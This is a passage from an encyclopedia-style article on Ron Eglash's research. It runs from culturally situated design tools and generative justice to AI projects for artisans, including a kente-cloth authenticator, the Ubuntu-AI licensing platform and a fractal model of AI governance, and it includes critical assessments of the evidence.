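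Random assignment makes this the most convincing of the evaluations, but the adinkra group had three days of lessons and the other group had two. Babbitt and colleagues say that the extra day covered the symbols' cultural significance and that both groups spent equal time on the mathematics. But an extra day with the researchers could still have raised the students' interest or given them more practice. The two programs also differed in ways other than their cultural content. The sample was small because the researchers wanted every student to have a computer, and they had already used every computer in the classroom, including the teachers'.

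None of these trials followed students long enough to find out whether they took more computing courses or entered computing careers, which was the purpose of the first NSF grant. Eglash or his collaborators also ran the two best studies. Other people have taken up the tools, including Pickford, Culler and colleagues at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte (*Teaching Computer Science Through Culturally Situated Design Tools*). The closest outside support that Babbitt and colleagues cite comes from a different programme, whose lessons based on Alaska Native knowledge also raised test scores compared with a control group.

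Teaching through culture also raises an objection in principle, because it can assume that a Black student must be interested in Africa or must learn in an African way. Eglash and Krishnamoorthy reject both ideas. They argue that children are still forming their identities, and that the tools counter the harmful beliefs that mathematical talent is racial and that doing well at school is "acting white". In their experimental class, the number of students who agreed that studying culture was boring fell from eight to four. A change of four students is weak evidence, but Babbitt and colleagues also noticed that some African American students preferred the Native American tools, and vice versa. These preferences fit Eglash's view better than the idea of simply matching students to their ancestors' crafts.

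### Adinkra cloth in Ghana

In 2010 Eglash took five engineering undergraduates to Ghana. In a post that the USC Center on Public Diplomacy republished as *Finding and Teaching Fractals in Ghana*, he wondered whether African children would also be interested in mixing mathematics with culture. Bennett, his co-investigator, was there to study how college students thought about AIDS.

Many adinkra symbols use curves from living things. *Sankofa*, a bird looking backwards, means that people can always return to their roots. Its neck follows a logarithmic spiral, which the software draws with the formula

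r = C^θ,

where r is the distance from the centre, θ is the angle turned and C sets how loosely the spiral opens. If C is 1.2 and the angle is in radians, each full turn makes the spiral about 3.1 times as wide. A braid whose plaits shrink and turn by the same amount at each step follows the same kind of curve. In the program, the pen is a photograph of the carver Paul Boakye's hand, and his knife always points along the line it is cutting.

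Eglash was interested in the economy of making the cloth. According to The Polytechnic, Rensselaer's student newspaper, the artisans boil bark from the badie tree to make ink and use the leftover fibres to grow mushrooms. The areas that supply the bark are protected from deforestation. The artisans Eglash met visibly enjoyed their work. He and his colleagues planned to replace the wood fires with solar energy.

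Eglash saw three kinds of value in adinkra making: labour value from the artisans' skilled work, ecological value from the trees and fungi, and expressive value, which he later called social value, from the meanings of the symbols. Much of each kind stayed with the people and the ecosystem that produced it. He admitted he could not generalise from one group to all adinkra makers. Babbitt and colleagues add that traditional artisans in the town of Ntonso now sell mainly to tourists, so this circular economy also depends on outside customers.

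### Generative justice

Eglash was giving talks on generative justice by 2013, and Rensselaer hosted a conference on it in 2014. *An Introduction to Generative Justice* (Eglash, 2016) gave the fullest definition. It includes producers' rights over their working conditions and the benefits of their work, and adds their communities' right to "nurture self-sustaining paths" for circulating what Eglash calls unalienated value.

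The word "unalienated" comes from Karl Marx, who contrasted artisans' satisfying work with factory labour, in which workers lose control of their work and its product. Eglash extends the idea to nature and self-expression. He looks for unalienated labour value in place of poverty, ecological value in place of pollution, and expressive value in place of human rights violations.

Eglash distinguishes generative justice from redistribution. He wants value to keep circulating among those who produce it, so that there is less to redistribute. In his account, a capitalist company takes value from workers and nature and sends some of it back through the market. A communist state also extracts value first, then returns it in forms such as consumer goods and chemical fertiliser.

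His historical model is Iroquois farming. The men of the tribal council distributed land to the clans. Clan mothers chose these men, could remove them if they were unfair, and organised shared labour on the family farms. In the fields, bacteria on bean roots fertilised the corn, the corn held up the beans, and squash leaves kept down the weeds.

The idea also changed how Eglash described his teaching. Educators often attribute the shortage of minority scientists to leaks in a pipeline from school to work. In *Culturally Situated Design Tools*, Eglash, Babbitt and colleagues object that the pipeline itself is extractive because it takes talented students away from their communities. They want the value to return to those communities. For example, the cornrow software attracted the owners of local braiding shops, who were worried about the pH of commercial hair products and suggested it as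 a topic. Their suggestion led to a new design tool, and one student later made and sold a pH-neutral product.

### The objection from exploitation

The most serious objection to generative justice is that bottom-up production can be a way to get cheap labor. Eglash's modern example is Arduino, a small circuit board whose design anyone may copy, change and sell. Users share their code and inventions, and by 2014 they had bought about 1.2 million boards. But factory workers in China made many of the boards. According to Eglash, Marxist critics such as Chopra and Dexter see the exploitation of these workers as the only significant part of the system, and the free sharing as a disguise for it. Others have pointed out that companies profit from unpaid contributors while celebrating participation.

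Eglash accepts that many such businesses are exploitative, and he knew the problem at first hand. Before his academic career, he worked as a well-paid programmer in Silicon Valley and, in a job his CV leaves out, as a low-paid worker soldering circuit boards by hand. He replies that people can choose how to organise bottom-up work. Uber's drivers have little control over the company, but drivers in Colorado and New Jersey set up unionised, worker-owned services that also use apps. At SparkFun, an American manufacturer of Arduino boards, an assembly worker with almost no training in electronics learned from the engineers across the hall and went on to design test equipment.

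Eglash's examples are a good answer to the claim that bottom-up production must be exploitative, but they support worker ownership much more strongly than they support open-source technology. The taxi cooperatives are fairer because the drivers own them, and an open design does not give anyone ownership of a factory. SparkFun's workers still had bosses, as Eglash says, and the company still imported its bare circuit boards.

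A related objection is that such projects are too small to matter. Eglash cites Noam Chomsky's criticism of Mondragon, the Spanish federation of worker cooperatives, that even a financially stable alternative is not enough if it cannot change the wider system. He leaves the question open but finds one promising model in a study of nineteen independent digital companies that worked for British public broadcasting. Some of them combined creative freedom with job security and humanitarian projects. The companies also had a large public customer, so this kind of bottom-up economy may need a good deal of public support. Eglash allows for that and says there is no reason to rule out government regulation as a way to help.

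## The move to Michigan and the work on AI, from 2018

Eglash joined the University of Michigan on 1 September 2018. His main post was at the School of Information, and he was also a professor at the Penny W. Stamps School of Art and Design. James (2018), in *Distinguished science and technology scholar joins UMSI faculty as professor of information*, quotes him as thrilled by the School of Information's mix of information science and "deep social inquiry". Bennett became a professor at Stamps, and the two kept working together.

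Eglash and Bennett had been interested in machines for some time. Eglash's CV lists a 2007 talk with Bennett on "cultural robotics" and a 2018 grant called "Artisanal Cyborgs". They made their first full argument about AI in 2019, with Lachney, Babbitt and two new colleagues at the School of Information: Lionel Robert, an associate professor, and Kwame Porter Robinson, a graduate student who later led the team's next AI project.

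### Automation for artisans

In *Automation for the Artisanal Economy*, Eglash, Robert and colleagues start from the forecast that AI will eliminate millions of jobs. They argue that handmade goods have some "immunity" because people value them for their human origins. Craft work is also unusually satisfying, while many jobs that machines could take are dull or dangerous. So they want automation to support an artisanal economy of small, worker-owned producers, which might grow enough to replace some of the lost jobs. The same six researchers made a similar case that year in *AI for a Generative Economy*, a symposium paper.

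They distrusted the way companies were selling robots. In public talks, one manufacturer showed people keeping their jobs and working beside the machines, while its chief executive told industry the machines would solve "the rising cost of labor".

An earlier study had found that people working with robots preferred to let the robot take control. The Michigan team found that preferences varied more among craft workers. African American participants used a fully automatic 3D printer to put their braiding designs on mannequin heads for hair salons. Anishinaabe students, from the Great Lakes, taped printouts of their designs to wood and shaped it by hand. Batik makers in Ghana had a growing heap of latex stamps that would not rot, so the team grew replacements from fungus in 3D-printed moulds. The fungus stamps held less wax and printed more patchily.

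Eglash and colleagues attribute the different choices to each group's traditions. But the groups were also making different things from different materials, so the choices may have had little to do with culture.

The most successful machine in the paper was a condom vending machine that used no AI. The team built it with a local workshop after people in Ghana said they were embarrassed to buy condoms in person. A year later, the operator still had to refill it every morning. Adinkra makers supplied a cloth cover for the bare metal, an arrangement that would have given them a share in the business, but the workshop later chose imported blue paint instead. Eglash and colleagues call their results hints for future research, which seems right, because craft workers were happy to use printers and sensors but nobody had yet tested whether AI could make their work profitable.

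The immunity argument also assumes that buyers can recognise handmade goods. In Ghana, factory-printed cloth was already taking customers from the weavers.

### Telling woven kente from printed cloth

Kente is a Ghanaian cloth handwoven in bright geometric patterns. Factories print the same patterns on ordinary cloth and sell it for less. Robinson, Eglash and colleagues (2020), in *Authente-Kente*, call the prints fake, although they accept that some printers may not intend to deceive anyone. The government of Kashmir had spent six million dollars on a facility to authenticate pashmina shawls, but kente weavers had no comparable funding. The team wanted tourists to be able to use a phone to check whether a cloth was genuine.

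They had only sixteen cloths, eight woven and eight printed, far too few to train a neural network in the usual way. So they cut 125 small square swatches from the picture of each cloth, 2,000 in all. To imitate photographs taken casually in a market, they randomly tilted the swatches, altered the colours slightly and added faint shadows.

They also avoided training the neural network itself. They used MobileNet, a network designed for phones that had already learned to recognise objects in photographs. It converts each swatch into more than 62,000 numbers describing its visual features. A statistical method called principal component analysis condensed these to 375 numbers, which kept 77% of the variation. Logistic regression then turned the 375 numbers, x₁ to x₃₇₅, into a probability that the cloth was handwoven:

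p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₃₇₅x₃₇₅)).

Training the system on kente meant finding the weights, b₀ to b₃₇₅, that best fitted swatches of known origin.

The team built and tuned the system with 1,500 swatches, then tested it on 500 from other cloths, because swatches from the same cloth look too alike for a fair test. The system classified 88% of the test swatches correctly, above the 60% pass mark the team had set. It did equally well on woven and printed cloth.

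Keeping the test cloths separate was the best part of the design. But the 500 test swatches came from just four cloths, two woven and two printed, with 125 swatches from each. Tossing a coin for each cloth would get all four right one time in sixteen.

A bigger worry is that the system may have learned partly from differences between the photographs rather than between the cloths, even though the team tried to match the lighting. Seven of the eight woven cloths were museum pieces, while the team photographed all the printed ones in May and June 2020. The smallest picture, of a museum piece, was 633 pixels wide, and the largest, of a print, was 2,981. Each swatch was 224 pixels wide, so it covered about a third of the width of the smallest picture and a thirteenth of the largest.

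Robinson and colleagues also explain why 88% might disappoint in practice. If 25 of the 500 cloths in a weaving village were prints, the system would catch 22 of them but also wrongly flag 57 of the 475 woven cloths, so only 28% of its warnings would be right (29% by their own rougher calculation). Tourists would fare worse in a market where 95% of the cloth is printed, because most of what the system labeled handwoven would be prints.

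The team hoped to build a phone app that would also show buyers videos of the weavers and explain the patterns, but the team tested only a laboratory mock-up.

### Artisanal Futures in Detroit

The NSF then paid for a larger project with hairstylists, clothing makers, urban farmers and other small businesses in Detroit, most of them Black-owned. According to the Center for Generative Justice's *Artisanal Futures*, the plan was for AI to help people make things, find local suppliers and sell directly to customers.

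Much of the help was more basic. One farm spent its technology money on solar power and water pumps, and a local grant paid for five more of these systems. For a farm without electricity or running water, this was probably more useful than AI. The group also worked on a delivery system that growers would own, so that large companies could not take a cut. The project also included an "African Futurist Greenhouse" at the city's African Bead Museum (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023). The group wanted to find out whether the museum could revive traditions such as making beads from seeds and dyes from plants.

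### OpenAI's grant and the AI double bind

In the 2019 papers, the artisans' main competitors were factories. Image generators soon posed a different threat, because they could learn an artist's style from pictures of the work and produce more like it.

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offered grants for experiments in letting the public help decide how AI should behave. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each, Moats and Ganguly report in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* In *Ubuntu-AI*, an article from about January 2025 by the Stamps School of Art & Design, Eglash recalls that OpenAI wanted public deliberation on matters such as which questions an AI should refuse. He and Bennett instead proposed to study "how to democratize the economics of AI", with ownership ideally going to the people who do most of society's hard work. OpenAI agreed to let them spend the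 money on that.

In *Interim Report for Ubuntu-AI*, Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023) address a problem they call the "AI double bind". Artists who let AI companies use their work are not paid and may have to compete with imitations of it. Those who refuse risk becoming invisible, because people increasingly look for information through AI. Gregory Bateson and his colleagues introduced the term "double bind" in the 1950s for a situation in which a person loses by obeying either of two demands.

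To illustrate the risk of invisibility, the team asked an AI-driven website for sample questions about African art. Most of the suggested questions were about Europe, such as when Picasso came under African influence. One website is weak evidence, but an African artist would understandably object.

The double bind is stronger for African artists as a group than for any one of them. A single weaver who withholds her pictures will hardly change what an AI system tells people about kente. In *Ron Eglash earns OVPR anti-racism grant* (Hindi, 2024), Eglash says that most AI companies "just grab whatever they can find online", so many artists never get the chance to refuse. Both points are good reasons for artists to bargain together.

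### How Ubuntu-AI works

Ubuntu-AI is a website meant to make that possible. Its name comes from an African ethical principle often summarised as "I am because we are". Micheal Nayebare, a doctoral student from Uganda, wrote the code, drawing on interviews he had done with Detroit artisans.

Artists join through local organisations such as textile guilds and women's craft groups, which check that their members are genuine and invite them. Each artist uploads a picture of a work and describes how and why they made it. Visitors can click on the picture to find out where to buy the work, or to contact the artist about a licence, for example to train an AI on it or print it in a book. They might also want to hire the artist to demonstrate a technique to a class.

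The team also planned to charge any AI company that wanted the whole collection and put the money in a fund for the artists. Dividing such a fund equally can leave each artist with very little (for example, $40,000 shared among 40,000 people is a dollar each), so Nayebare and colleagues proposed a lottery. They set aside $40,000 of OpenAI's grant to give an "artist of the week" $1,000 for forty weeks. They admitted that a lottery sounded impersonal for a project named after ubuntu, and planned to let groups pool their tickets.

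However, a lottery doesn't increase the average payment. Among the 400 artists the platform later reached, an equal split would have given each $100, while forty prizes would have left at least nine in ten with nothing. Nayebare, Eglash and colleagues (2023) say on the project's web page, *Ubuntu-AI*, that they used the grant to pay artists for taking part and have distributed over $40,000. They don't mention a lottery, so they may have reconsidered it.

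The team favours neural style transfer for licensing. A user supplies a photograph and an artwork, and the program produces a version of the photograph in the artwork's style. A neural network compares the new picture with the photograph's content, measured by which visual features appear where, and with the artwork's style, measured by which features tend to appear together. The program keeps adjusting the picture until it is close to both. In one test, the researchers used a licensed artwork from the platform to turn a photograph of a Detroit partner into a portrait based on traditional Ethiopian art.

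Style transfer makes it clear which artist to pay, because the user chooses a particular artwork. With a model trained on millions of images, it is very hard to work out how much each artist contributed to an output. But the networks used for style transfer have usually been trained on large collections of other people's photographs, and those people are still not paid.

The artists also write questions that could lead someone to their work, such as which plants go into adinkra dye. The plan was to use these questions to test a language model based on the collection. AI companies often pay people poorly to write and score such tests, whereas these artists have their own reason to do it well. Some artists may add false or irrelevant material to attract attention. Nayebare and colleagues call this a good problem to have, and probably fixable, but don't say how they would fix it.

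### What the artists have so far

By about January 2025, Ubuntu-AI had 400 contributors from Nigeria, Ghana, Uganda, South Africa, Kenya, Namibia and Côte d'Ivoire. Artists had also tried a prototype of the first AI tool, which takes a picture of fabric scraps and suggests something to make from them, such as a hexagonal bag.

They did not yet own the platform. According to the interim report, contributors could comment on each other's work, and forums, deliberation software and finally the transfer of ownership would follow. In August 2026 the project page still described all three as future steps. Control by African artisans was still an aim in 2024, though Hindi wrote that year that the platform puts them in control.

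The project page also names no AI company that has paid for the collection. This is the most serious difficulty, because the artists can only bargain if someone needs what they have. In *AI governance through fractal scaling*, Eglash, Nayebare and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that rich AI companies can buy huge image archives, and that OpenAI had already made agreements with Shutterstock and the Associated Press. Four hundred artists can't match those archives in quantity, so their best hope is to offer accurate information about African work that the archives lack.

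In September 2024 Eglash and Bennett won an anti-racism grant from the university to connect the platform with Detroit. Shipping goods from Africa was expensive and caused a lot of carbon emissions, so they proposed that Detroit workshops make products from designs licensed from African artists. The designers' share of the profit would go to Africa. The 2019 paper had described the opposite arrangement, in which a French designer sends a file to Senegal for printing and takes part of the profit, as "suspiciously neocolonial". Six students and six artisans were to try the Detroit plan with laser cutters and 3D printers, after AI training from Robinson, who had become an assistant professor at Wayne State University.

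### Local ownership and global rules

Moats and Ganguly interviewed members of several teams that OpenAI had funded. They criticise the programme for assuming that public participation must work on a large scale, concern a single general-purpose AI model and end in agreed principles. Ubuntu-AI was an exception because it started with a particular community. Its team was also the only one that tried to work out how the people affected could have some ownership. Many teams suspected that OpenAI was not very interested in their results.

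Eglash told Moats and Ganguly that he rejected the choice between large-scale participation and local projects, which can seem too small to affect how powerful AI systems behave. His alternative is the "fractal" model in the 2024 paper, which compares AI governance to a tree. In American law, the Constitution is like the trunk, hard to change and the same for everyone, while local ordinances are like twigs and can change overnight. Eglash and colleagues want AI to follow universal human rights everywhere, so that it never tells anyone that education is harmful to women. Communities and workers would own AI systems locally and decide how to use them.

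The paper also proposes a way of measuring online discussions, whose replies branch like a tree. It starts with a model tree in which every branch splits into two new ones, each 60% as long. A new branch has 0.6³, or about 0.22, of the volume of the old one, so the two together have about 0.43 of it. On logarithmic axes, a graph of the total volume at each level against the inverse of a single branch's volume is a straight line with slope −β. Here β is about 0.55, and the paper's formula for the dimension,

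D = (2 − β) / 2,

gives about 0.73. Bushier trees score higher. For an online discussion, Eglash and colleagues give each comment a size that depends on how much conversation it sparked, and an invented example scores 0.61. They suggest that a low score could warn a moderator that a discussion is dying out, and a high one that it is becoming chaotic.

The measure is not ready for that use. Its formula differs from the one for sound signals, which doesn't apply when β is this low, so the score is only an index for comparing discussions. The paper has no data from real discussions to show which scores go with good decisions. A vicious quarrel can also branch in the same way as a useful debate.

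The comparison with law is more helpful, though it leaves out the hardest cases. Somebody has to decide which questions belong to the trunk. Eglash and colleagues recall that in 1947 American anthropologists opposed a universal list of rights because they feared that Western nations would use it to impose their own morality. If a community that owns its AI disagrees with the global rules about abortion, for example, either the community gives way or the rules are not global. Eglash and colleagues answer that the rules should grow out of local organisations. But they also say that an authoritarian hierarchy can be fractal, so the shape of a system does not guarantee that power comes from below.

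### Eglash's recent views on AI

Eglash's stated worry about AI is mainly who owns it. The 2024 paper warns of danger if the most powerful AI serves a few corporations or autocratic states without democratic control over its alignment, meaning the values it follows. It argues that a society has little reason to debate what chatbots should say if it lets AI's owners take value from workers, communities and nature at will. The interim report likewise expresses hope for a kind of liberation that goes far beyond "mere 'alignment'".

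In *Computing for Community-Based Economies*, Robinson, Eglash and colleagues (2025) set out three principles for using AI and other computing in local economies. Value should return to the people and ecosystems that produced it, and technology should support both individual freedom and mutual aid. The third principle, which they call "prefigurative", is that a project must practise equality during its development rather than promise it for later. Ubuntu-AI seems to fall short of this standard, because its artists are still waiting for ownership.

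The 2025 paper gives the state a clear role in providing the legal structures that worker-owned businesses need. In 2024, Eglash and colleagues suggested that governments could support community-owned "public AI", much as California lets cities set up public banks.

*Decolonial AI Designing Technologies for Generative Justice*, an event page from the Humanities Institute at the University of California, Santa Cruz, calls Eglash a former professor at Michigan. It says the work in Detroit and Africa requires "full stack decolonization" because extraction happens at every layer of the technology, from infrastructure to algorithms. Eglash's projects have so far changed only some of those layers. Robinson and colleagues concede that even a well-run local economy will almost certainly depend on extraction somewhere in its supply chain, and give the chip industry as an example.
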